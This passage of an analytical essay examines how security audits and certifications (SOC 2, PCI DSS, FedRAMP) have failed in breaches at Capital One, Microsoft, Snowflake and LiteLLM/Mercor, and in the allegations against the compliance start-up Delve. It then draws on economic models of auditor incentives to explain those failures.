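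Frequent lapses also make a certificate less useful to the people who rely on it. If nearly three-quarters of companies are no longer fully compliant at their next check, a merchant shouldn't assume that its processor still is. The lapse could be as minor as a single overdue policy review or as serious as an exposed database, and the merchant can't tell which from a list of certified companies.

Some of the card brands' rules seem to have made theft harder. In 2006 Visa began a campaign to stop merchants storing the most sensitive card data, including PINs and the full contents of the magnetic stripe. By March 2013 every large merchant had confirmed that it no longer stored such data. These were the merchants' own statements, but they are consistent with the Target breach, in which the thieves had to capture card data as it passed through the tills.

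Visa has since tried to make stolen data worthless as well. Chip cards generate a new code for each purchase, and tokenisation gives an online shop a substitute for the card number. Visa now excuses eligible merchants from proving PCI DSS compliance if at least 75 per cent of their transactions use chip terminals or approved encryption or tokenisation. A hospital can likewise limit what thieves could steal from an AI vendor by removing names and record numbers from text before sending it, wherever the task allows.

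## Certified services and breaches in cloud computing

After a breach, the card brands could say the merchant had stopped complying. In cloud computing, the provider and its customer each control part of the system, so each can blame the other. In the 2019 Capital One breach, the weakness was in the settings of Capital One, the cloud customer. In the 2023 Microsoft breach, it was in the provider's systems, which had passed a government security review. In the 2024 Snowflake breaches, customers had not switched on a protection that Snowflake offered but did not require.

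### Capital One's firewall

Capital One, one of the largest American banks, moved to the cloud early. It had eight data centres in 2014 and closed all of them before 2021, moving its systems to AWS. Neto, Madnick and colleagues, in *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, use court records and outside analyses to reconstruct how a former Amazon employee copied the bank's data in March 2019:

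1. She found a web firewall that the bank had misconfigured.
2. Through it, she tricked a server into sending requests on her behalf, a technique called server-side request forgery.
3. The server asked AWS's metadata service, which supplies programs with temporary credentials, and passed the credentials to her.
4. The credentials opened more than 700 storage folders, and she copied nearly 30 gigabytes.

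The data concerned about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. Capital One (2019) acknowledged that the intruder could also decrypt data, though the bank had replaced most Social Security numbers with substitute values, which remained protected. The bank's logs had recorded the intruder's commands, but it learned of the problem only on 17 July, almost four months later, when an outsider emailed it.

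An audit of AWS would not have prevented this breach, because it tests AWS's controls and not an individual customer's firewall. AWS may still have met the requirements for every certificate it held.

The bank had security standards of its own to follow. Neto and colleagues compare the attack with a widely used framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and conclude that its controls would probably have stopped the intruder if the bank had applied them effectively. Companies can interpret the framework for themselves, and by their account the bank managed its credentials but did not limit each one to what its holder needed. The evidence that the bank had adopted the framework is thin, since it comes partly from job advertisements, but the regulator also found serious weaknesses in the bank's controls.

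In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the bank's firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended". He wrote that request forgery was not the main factor and was only one of several ways the intruder could have reached the data.

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren disagreed, arguing in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, that Amazon's competitors had dealt with request forgery years earlier and that Amazon therefore "shares some responsibility". Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, told Fortune (2019) that AWS's set-up had made the breach "much worse".

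In November 2019, according to BTW Media, AWS released a version of the metadata service with extra protection for such requests, which gives the critics some support. The protection still depended on customers' settings, because requiring the new version was optional.

The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), held the bank responsible. In August 2020 it fined the bank $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for correcting the deficiencies too slowly (OCC, 2020). The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) adds that the bank's internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses in its cloud systems, and that the board failed to make managers deal with some of the concerns the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings.

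Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the penalty as the first significant one against a bank over a data breach. The penalty was about 75 cents per person affected, or roughly one day of the bank's 2018 revenue. CIO Dive reported that the Federal Reserve also ordered the parent company's board to submit a plan for better risk management within 90 days.

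Neither the order nor the OCC's announcement mentions AWS, so a deployer in a regulated industry should expect its regulator to ask about the deployer's own controls, however good its provider's certificates are. An internal audit won't necessarily make up for what those certificates leave out. Capital One's internal auditors were much better placed to find the problem than AWS's auditors were, and they still missed a lot of it.

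### A stolen key at Microsoft

In May 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Microsoft's Exchange Online. They got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, explains how the hackers got in.

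When somebody logs in, Microsoft issues a token that its mail system accepts as proof of identity, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016 and could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

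Microsoft had several chances to prevent this. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It stopped replacing consumer keys by hand in 2021, after a large outage linked to that work, and had no automatic warning about old keys. Other providers had better protection. Google, for example, records as many of its tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record.

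The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised what Microsoft told customers afterwards. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation for the theft of the key. Microsoft soon realised it had no evidence that the key had been in the location it described, but published a correction only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. By then it still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

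According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had authorised GCC, the version of Microsoft's government cloud that the hackers entered. The Board found that the government's security requirements did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have checked every requirement honestly and still passed a service that relied on a seven-year-old key. The pass would have been correct under the criteria, but it would not have made the customer any safer.

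Customers could do little to prevent the intrusion, and the FBI assured one victim, Congressman Don Bacon, that he had done nothing wrong. But a customer, the State Department, discovered it with an alert that its security team had written to monitor a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. The British victims didn't have the log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

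Microsoft cooperated fully with the review, but the Board disagreed with the company's claim that the errors in its public explanation were "not material". Robert Joyce, a Board member who was then the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, credits Microsoft with significant later efforts to replace outdated technology and improve basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

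The Board could only recommend that Microsoft, a provider with more than a billion customers, publish a plan for reform. It could not punish Microsoft because, according to CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*, the Board is neither a regulator nor an enforcement authority. Capital One, by contrast, was a cloud customer with a regulator that could fine it.

### Snowflake and the optional second login step

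Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data. From April 2024, thieves logged in to customers' accounts with stolen passwords, copied the data and demanded money. Google's security firm Mandiant found that more than 160 customers were victims, including Santander and Ticketmaster, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the cost to victims and the thieves' gains at more than $2 million.

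The thieves mostly used passwords that malware had collected from computers outside Snowflake, some as early as 2020. TechTarget reported that at least 79.7 per cent of the accounts they used had login details already known to have been exposed. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would have made a stolen password much less useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists the lack of multi-factor login first among Mandiant's three reasons the attacks succeeded.

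According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant traced every incident it handled to poorly protected customer login details and found no evidence that the thieves had entered through Snowflake's own corporate systems. The analysis was not wholly independent, because Snowflake contributed to it, but the number of old passwords still in use supports its conclusion.

Even so, Snowflake could have made multi-factor login compulsory. A single customer that leaves it off has probably been careless, but the provider should reconsider its default setting when more than 160 do so.

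An auditor could truthfully report that a service like Snowflake's offers multi-factor login, and a SOC 2 report might list using it as the customer's responsibility. A hospital that reads only the auditor's opinion would miss that detail. The hospital needs to know whether its vendor requires multi-factor login for every account that can open patients' recordings, including the vendor's own accounts with its suppliers.

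### How FedRAMP reuses one authorisation

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could reuse one security review. A cloud provider hires and pays an outside assessor to test its service against federal standards. On one common route, an agency then does its own review and authorises the service for its own use. FedRAMP's staff check the results afterwards.

FedRAMP recognised that this payment could create a conflict of interest and encouraged assessors to tell its staff confidentially about problems they did not want to raise with their clients or include in official reports. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that this revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but admitted that it undermined the purpose of having independent assessors. Agencies that read only the official report would not learn what the assessor had said in private.

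### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a suite of Microsoft cloud services for highly sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and began using it. When the service reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole suite, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online. More than three years later, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still did not have the detail they wanted. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

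A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team covered only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and an attached report warning agencies of unknown risks.

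The team's main reason was that a refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP's rules had allowed those agencies to adopt it during the review, and the Justice Department's approval had encouraged them to. Each new user made a refusal more disruptive.

The investigation shows that FedRAMP approved a service its reviewers did not understand. It doesn't prove that the encryption was bad, since good encryption with poor diagrams could have led to the same dispute. But the Justice Department later discovered that its own review had missed Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain the department's cloud systems. The department barred non-citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about this before 2020, but it acknowledges that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers. It has since ended the practice in government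 systems.

The companies and the government dispute much of the criticism:

- **Microsoft** says that it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of its authorisation. It blames the dispute over diagrams on the lack of a standard for drawing them.
- **Kratos**, one of two assessors that Microsoft hired, stands by its assessment. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both assessors had privately admitted that they could not get enough information. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP put it on a corrective plan, with which Kratos disagreed.
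- **The General Services Administration (GSA)**, which runs FedRAMP, says that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It defended the programme's reforms but did not answer written questions about GCC High.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, argued that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their findings or take its complaints to them. This is a reasonable criticism of a system with overlapping reviews. But if FedRAMP had followed his advice, it would have had to rely on an assessor it believed was not pressing Microsoft hard enough.

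### What FedRAMP 20x changes

FedRAMP now has few people to question an assessor's work. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. MeriTalk counted more than 500 authorised services, so the budget comes to less than $20,000 a year for each.

The GSA also takes a modest view of FedRAMP's role, telling ProPublica that it is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. A 2024 White House memorandum had called for an expert programme that could test providers' claims. Many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, so under the GSA's approach they depend heavily on the provider and the assessor that the provider pays.

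FedRAMP launched a redesign called 20x in 2025. It aims to speed up authorisation by replacing much of the written documentation with automated evidence, and to let providers apply without an agency sponsor. The programme's 2026 rules introduced its new certification classes.

Automated evidence could help with a failure like the one at Microsoft. A daily check on the age of signing keys would have flagged the 2016 key long before 2023, if someone had thought to include it. Automation is less likely to settle a dispute like the one over GCC High, where reviewers needed an explanation of how a complicated system worked. It also doesn't by itself change who pays the assessor.

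If FedRAMP no longer required a sponsor, no agency would have to adopt a product before FedRAMP had finished its review, as the Justice Department did, and then have a reason to defend it. But FedRAMP would also lose the sponsoring agency's own review, and with so few staff it might struggle to replace that review.

The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended changes aimed more directly at the Exchange Online failure. It wanted FedRAMP to re-examine old authorisations periodically, starting with widely used or especially valuable services, and to convene government experts for special reviews in high-impact cases. It also asked NIST to keep updating its security controls as threats change. These measures need skilled people, and FedRAMP has fewer of them now that it is smaller.

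### AI services on the same clouds

ProPublica links the cuts at FedRAMP to AI because the US government is encouraging agencies to adopt cloud-based AI tools that draw on large amounts of sensitive information. The GSA's own description of FedRAMP does not support the assumption that government experts have examined an authorised tool's security in depth, but an agency may rely on that assumption when it buys one.

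AI customers are also responsible for some settings themselves, including on AWS's Bedrock. If the hospital's vendor built its assistant on Bedrock and let it read every patient's recordings when it needed only the current patient's, the vendor would be repeating Capital One's mistake with permissions. The hospital would not learn of this from AWS's audit reports.

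## The allegations against Delve and the breaches at its customers

Delve, a San Francisco start-up that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates, is accused of writing auditors' conclusions itself before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Delve denies this. If true, it would be worse than what happened at Heartland, whose assessors missed a flaw, or at Microsoft, which passed a review whose requirements had gaps. The accusation became public in March 2026, and by the end of April attackers had compromised two of Delve's clients, the AI gateway LiteLLM and the start-up Context AI. The breaches then spread to Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI models, and to the web-hosting company Vercel.

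### What Delve sold

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 and raised $32 million in July 2025. They sold software that helps companies prepare for compliance audits. In its AWS product listing, Delve says that its AI agents fit the work to each client, and that the platform collects evidence automatically and fills out security questionnaires. The standards it lists include SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001.

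The anonymous deepdelver, who claims to work for a former client, says Delve's sales staff promised a SOC 2 report for about ten hours' work. They first asked for $15,000. When the client mentioned a competitor, they cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test.

A platform can properly supply templates, pull records from the client's systems and request missing items, but the auditor has to do the testing and draw the conclusions. If the platform also writes the auditor's findings, the same company has prepared the evidence and judged it.

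The boundary is less clear for the system description, which auditors often draft, as Linford & Company acknowledged. Identical test results for two clients are harder to explain than identical descriptions, which may come from a shared template.

### The leaked drafts

In late December 2025, an anonymous sender emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to anyone. In March, deepdelver published an analysis, written with people at other clients, of 575 files from the leak. The files were 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and 81 ISO 27001 forms.

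All but one of the 494 drafts contain the same sentence about security software that automatically scans the company's devices. The shared wording alone proves little, but the sentence also appeared in the report for deepdelver's employer, which had never installed such software. One client, Duos Edge, replaced the standard description with its own detailed one. Its report still had the same controls and auditor's conclusions as the others, and many of the security measures in the new description were not among the controls tested.

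The Type II results are more damaging. In all 259 drafts, the auditor's tests and conclusions are identical, and the same four controls are marked as untestable. The stated reasons for three of them were that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles and no departing customers. The fourth, cyber insurance, was supposedly untestable because there had been no cyber incident, but an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy.

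Any one of these results is plausible for a small company over three months, which deepdelver gives as the usual audit period. But if each company had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers, the chance that 259 independent companies all lost none would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000. The true number of companies is lower, because the spreadsheet contains repeats and test entries. A start-up with three customers may also well keep them all, and if each company's chance were 99 per cent, the chance for all 259 would rise to about 7 per cent. Even then, chance would not explain why the sentence about incidents is missing the same word in every draft.

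Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion, although the clients had not yet filled in the highlighted parts for a short company description, a network diagram, an organisation chart and a signature. In one row of the spreadsheet, somebody had typed "g" as the company's name, and the file generated from that row includes an independent auditor's report on "g".

The passages about cloud suppliers are also the same, apart from the supplier's name, whether the client used AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. They list generalities, such as that the system is protected against unauthorised access, rather than the controls expected of the cloud host. Such boilerplate isn't unusual (METR's report has some too), so it is weak evidence of fraud. But the same text says that the client uses a particular kind of protected gateway for remote access, and deepdelver says Delve's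 platform never asked for evidence of one.

Buyers could also have misread the scope. According to deepdelver, in every Type II report that went through Delve's usual SOC 2 auditor, management's assertion refers to all five SOC 2 categories, including privacy and processing integrity, but the tests cover only security. A hospital that read the assertion and skipped the table of tests would have thought that all five had been tested.

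The analysis mainly covers SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For ISO 42001, deepdelver says Delve sent clients to outside consultants who did the work by hand, so the evidence about templates doesn't extend to AI management certificates.

### What readers can check

Delve has largely confirmed that the leaked files are genuine. Kaushik told clients, in an email that deepdelver reproduces, that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He later called it "our audit tracking spreadsheet" in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but in both Kaushik treats the spreadsheet as Delve's own.

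Delve's other answers come mostly from Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, which it published on 20 March according to TechInformed.

| Allegation | What an outsider can check | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all drafts share the same text | The leaked files, which deepdelver links to | Overlap is expected, because clients adopt standard controls and auditors supply templates |
| Auditors' conclusions came before clients' descriptions | The unfinished drafts among those files | Auditors test controls independently before they issue final reports |
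| Final reports match the drafts | Final reports, if clients will share them | Delve does not prescribe final reports |
| Delve supplied fake evidence | The template for board minutes. Whether a meeting took place rests on the client's word. | Templates are starting points that clients must review and change |
| Only 14 integrations collect data automatically | Little, without access to the platform | There are more than 120 |

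The third row matters most, because a draft with conclusions already in it could be innocent if the auditor then did the tests and corrected any errors. For a client called Ziina, deepdelver compared the draft with the final report and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature, and it reports the same for other clients in the spreadsheet. If that is right, it is much more likely that the auditors did no meaningful tests than that their tests confirmed every prewritten result at one company after another.

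Delve's point about templates is fair for policies and system descriptions. It doesn't explain identical findings, because 200 companies can have the same standard controls while the evidence about those controls differs. For example, one company will have changed its chief engineer and another will have lost a customer.

Other parts of the case rest on deepdelver's word. Its employer says it held no board meetings and made no daily backups, yet received a report in which an auditor confirmed that it had done both. It also says Delve marked training and background checks as complete for employees who had undergone neither. Outsiders can't verify these claims without the company's name. The employer is also not a neutral witness, since it says it knowingly adopted false policies and sent customers questionnaire answers based on them. These embarrassing admissions make its account more believable,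 but they also show that it shared the blame.

Four days after its first reply, Delve offered clients free re-audits, free penetration tests and direct contact with their auditors. Kaushik later apologised, saying that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said it was removing some audit firms and halting all automation that touched audit work. He still described the posts as a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Delve would have had less reason to halt that automation if its software had only passed evidence to independent auditors, though the changes are not an admission of fraud. Delve could settle much of the argument by publishing how many clients pass the re-audits.

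### The audit firms and the investors

According to deepdelver, more than 99 per cent of Delve's recent clients went through one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. It alleges that both operate from India behind American mailing addresses and sign whatever Delve gives them. The addresses and company records are public. The more serious claim is that a director of Gradient offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total, but this comes from private messages that deepdelver chose not to publish. The matching reports are much better evidence than the addresses, because readers can tell little about the quality of an auditor's work from where it is based.

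Delve replied that the firms in its network are independent, accredited and used by other compliance platforms too. If other platforms do use them, the problem might extend beyond Delve's clients. Kaushik did not name the firms that Delve was dropping.

Lovable, a well-known AI company, had a different auditor, Prescient Assurance. Prescient's report has tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, and deepdelver assumes that Delve misled Prescient rather than colluded with it. But the description in the report contained Delve's standard text, including security measures that Prescient had not tested. An auditor can therefore test the listed controls itself and still issue a report with doubtful claims elsewhere in it.

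According to the advisory firm DevelopmentCorporate, deepdelver published a second post on 28 March, with screenshots and recorded conversations from another whistleblower. Delve lost clients and support over the dispute. Inc. reported that three clients, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, had announced they were moving to rival platforms. Infinity Compliance reported that Delve had also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it.

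### From LiteLLM to Mercor

The hospital had good reason to ask first about LiteLLM, the gateway in its chain of suppliers. In early March 2026, the answer would have been reassuring, because LiteLLM's website claimed a SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reported after the attack that LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve.

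In late March attackers put malware into LiteLLM's open-source software. The malware stole login details from the computers that installed it, and used them to get into more accounts and steal more. According to TechCrunch, it got in through another piece of open-source software that LiteLLM relied on. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, says that a group called TeamPCP used LiteLLM's stolen publishing credentials to release two malicious versions. These reports could both be true, if the group used that other software to steal the credentials.

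The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, and thousands of systems downloaded them automatically. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, discovered the malware because a bug in it made his computer shut down. Without that bug, the malicious versions might have stayed up for much longer.

Mercor pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train models for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On 31 March it confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, recorded interviews and identity documents. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

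LiteLLM dropped Delve within days, Digital Today reported. LiteLLM said it would recertify using Vanta, a competing platform, and hire its own independent auditor, according to AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*.

### The lawsuits

People whose data Mercor held began suing on 1 April. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. One of them, *Gill v. Mercor*, proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. It alleges that Mercor lacked multi-factor login, did not encrypt sensitive data and did not limit who could open it.

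A case filed in Texas on 5 April, *White v. Mercor*, also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM. The complaint alleges that LiteLLM used false certifications to persuade users such as Mercor that it was secure. Mercor was never a customer of Delve, so a court that accepted this argument would hold a compliance platform responsible to people two steps removed from its client.

The plaintiffs will have some difficulty. Their complaint cites at least 494 fabricated reports, but 494 is the number of SOC 2 files in the leak, and some of those are tests for companies with names like "g". The complaint also treats LiteLLM's move to Vanta as an implicit admission that its certifications were inadequate, but LiteLLM would have had reason to leave even if its audit had been perfect, because customers had stopped trusting Delve. The plaintiffs may also need to show that Mercor relied on the certifications,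 which could be hard because developers often install free software without asking for an audit report.

When ComplianceHub.Wiki reviewed the first five suits in April, no court had found any of the defendants liable. It cites a survey of data-breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payouts were $1 to $5 per person. At those rates, a settlement covering 40,000 people would total $40,000 to $200,000, which is very little for a company valued at $10 billion, though the sensitivity of the data could raise the total.

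IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications held by Delve's clients are flawed, companies that relied on those certifications may be liable. For example, a hospital that sent patients' data to a vendor because the vendor had a SOC 2 report would have to explain why it thought the report was enough.

### Context AI, Vercel and Lovable

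In April, Context AI, which trains AI agents, disclosed a security incident that had led to a data breach at Vercel. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's security certifications. As at Mercor, a small AI company with apparently good credentials became the way into a much larger one.

TechCrunch also mentioned a security incident at Lovable, which had left Delve by then. The incident adds little to the argument against Delve, because a reputable auditor had tested Lovable's controls.

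Three Delve clients had incidents in quick succession, but they make up less than 0.2 per cent of the more than 1,700 customers Delve says it has. Concluding that Delve's clients were unusually vulnerable would require knowing the incident rate among similar start-ups with honest audits. After March, journalists also had a reason to check whether each newly breached company had used Delve, and no comparable reason to check whether it had used a competitor.

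### Would an honest audit have stopped the attacks?

An honest audit probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. The auditor would have had to examine how LiteLLM published its software, notice the weakness and get LiteLLM to fix it before March, and the fix would have had to stop this particular attack. If each of those four steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the audit would have prevented the attack about 6 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, it would have prevented it about 41 per cent of the time.

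Even the first step is doubtful. LiteLLM offered its reports to customers on its paid enterprise plan, but the malware was in its open-source package, so the audit might not have covered how LiteLLM released that package. If it did, the auditor would have checked LiteLLM's own written controls, perhaps that a second person approves each change. Attackers with stolen publishing credentials can skip that approval. A stricter company might accept only fixed, previously checked versions of its dependencies and use publishing credentials that expire within minutes. SOC 2 doesn't require either measure by name, so LiteLLM could have passed an honest audit without them.

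An audit can also only check in advance whether the company is likely to notice a 40-minute attack, and can't respond while one is happening.

Mercor's own controls probably mattered more than LiteLLM's to the people whose documents were stolen. A company that waits a few days before installing new versions would not have installed the malicious ones. One that gives each program access only to the data it needs would have lost much less when the credentials leaked. If the allegations in *Gill* are true, an honest audit of Mercor would have had a far better chance of reducing the harm than an honest audit of LiteLLM, because SOC 2 auditors routinely check for multi-factor login and encryption.

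Whether an audit would have helped Context AI depends on how the attackers got in. It could well have helped if they used a stolen password or an employee's poorly protected laptop. According to deepdelver, Delve's process was weak on laptop security because employees secured their own laptops and uploaded screenshots of the settings only once, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the settings had stayed on. The screenshots also showed no username or device number to identify the laptop. If the attackers used a software flaw that nobody knew about, almost no audit would have helped.

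The best argument that honest audits would have helped is that companies have to prepare for them. At deepdelver's company, getting certified through Delve took about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee. When the company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours. Somebody who spends that long reviewing a company's accounts, backups and suppliers will find old passwords and forgotten servers, and will probably fix some of them whether or not the auditor would have asked. This benefit is spread over many small risks, so it is difficult to connect to any one breach.

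Delve's alleged conduct would be serious even if neither attack had happened, because it would have hidden from buyers reasons to reject a vendor. Many of deepdelver's large customers never looked at its SOC 2 report or only checked that it had one. Others asked for the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had a penetration test, and its risk assessment was Delve's template, so it couldn't answer honestly without endangering the sales. Several buyers discovered with one email what the SOC 2 report had concealed, and the company lost those sales.

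## Who pays the assurance provider and who supervises it

Delve stands accused of dishonesty, but an honest auditor also has reasons to go easy on the vendor that hires it.

A hospital won't sign a contract until its vendor has a SOC 2 report, so the vendor wants a clean one within weeks. It asks three accounting firms for a price and a delivery date, which it can compare much more easily than the quality of their testing. The vendor gains little by paying extra for a firm that finds more problems. If the firm it hires insists on a qualified opinion, the vendor may lose the hospital's business, and next year it can hire one of the other two. The hospital never learns which firms the vendor rejected or why.

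Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". Compliance-software companies add to the pressure by referring clients in bulk. An accounting firm that gets half its work from one such company depends on that company much more than on any single vendor it refers. The accounting firm's independence comes into question if it accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the software company promises clients a favourable result.

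Some pressures also favour honest reports. A firm that signs false ones can lose its licence and its other clients, and some vendors want to hear about their weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Economists who study credit ratings have worked out when the fear of exposure is enough to keep raters honest.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the rating for free. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of this arrangement after many top-rated mortgage investments collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

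In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency studies the investment and gets a signal that is right with probability e. The agency then shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays the fee f only if it wants the rating published. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns the fee only by calling the investment good.

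If the agency ignores a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and stop believing its ratings. That costs the agency future profits worth R. After a bad signal, the investment is bad with probability e and so defaults with probability e × p. The agency therefore tells the truth if

f < e × p × R

In words, reputation is enough when the fee for one false rating is smaller than the expected loss of future business.

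A SOC 2 auditor normally gets this year's fee whatever it finds, so by being strict it mostly risks losing the client's business in later years. Suppose that business is worth $20,000, the auditor is 90 per cent sure a weakness is real, and being caught passing the client despite it would cost the auditor $1 million. If a real weakness has a 2 per cent chance of causing a breach that somebody traces back to the audit, the expected loss from passing the client is 0.9 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $18,000, which is less than the value of the business. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to $27,000, and the auditor is better off reporting the weakness.

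For most SOC 2 reports, the chance that a poor audit will be exposed is probably low, because many weak controls never lead to a breach, and after a breach few people ask to see the auditor's working papers. Honesty then depends on how much other business the auditor has to lose. A firm with thousands of clients across many industries risks far more than one that opened last year to serve a single software platform.

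Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value. This happens in booms, when defaults are also rarer. A hospital that files its vendor's SOC 2 report without reading it is like those investors. Agencies in the model favour larger and repeat customers, which is a reason to worry about accounting firms that depend on one source of referrals.

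Investors can be worse off with two competing rating agencies than with one, because an issuer can get two ratings and publish only the better one. The slides for Skreta and Veldkamp's *Rating-Shopping* (2008) raise the possibility that published ratings are biased even when every agency is honest. For example, if an honest auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious weakness, a vendor that tries three auditors and publishes the best result has a 49 per cent chance of a clean report (1 − 0.8^3). Few vendors would pay for three full SOC 2 examinations, but it would be much cheaper for a company to commission several private tests of an AI model and publish only the best result.

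Bolton and colleagues examine an agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main agencies under which issuers pay in advance, whatever the rating. In their model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings but does not stop issuers from shopping for better ratings, so the agencies would also have to disclose every rating they produce. Payment in advance also gives an agency less reason to invest in accuracy, because it earns the same fee however carefully it works, so somebody may need to oversee its methods.

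Some economists doubt that the fee is the main problem. Cole and Cooley call much of regulators' concern about issuers paying for ratings "a distraction". The SOC 2 market gives this view some support. If buyers demand a report but never read it, they create a market for bad reports no matter who pays.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

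The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Team members needed relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Yet a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements.

The experiment included all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. In 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, followed new rules:

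- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Other plants reported paying about $480 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors about $1,050 per audit and the rest $700 or $800.

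The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the study, the researchers had the colleges check a sample of those plants as well, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
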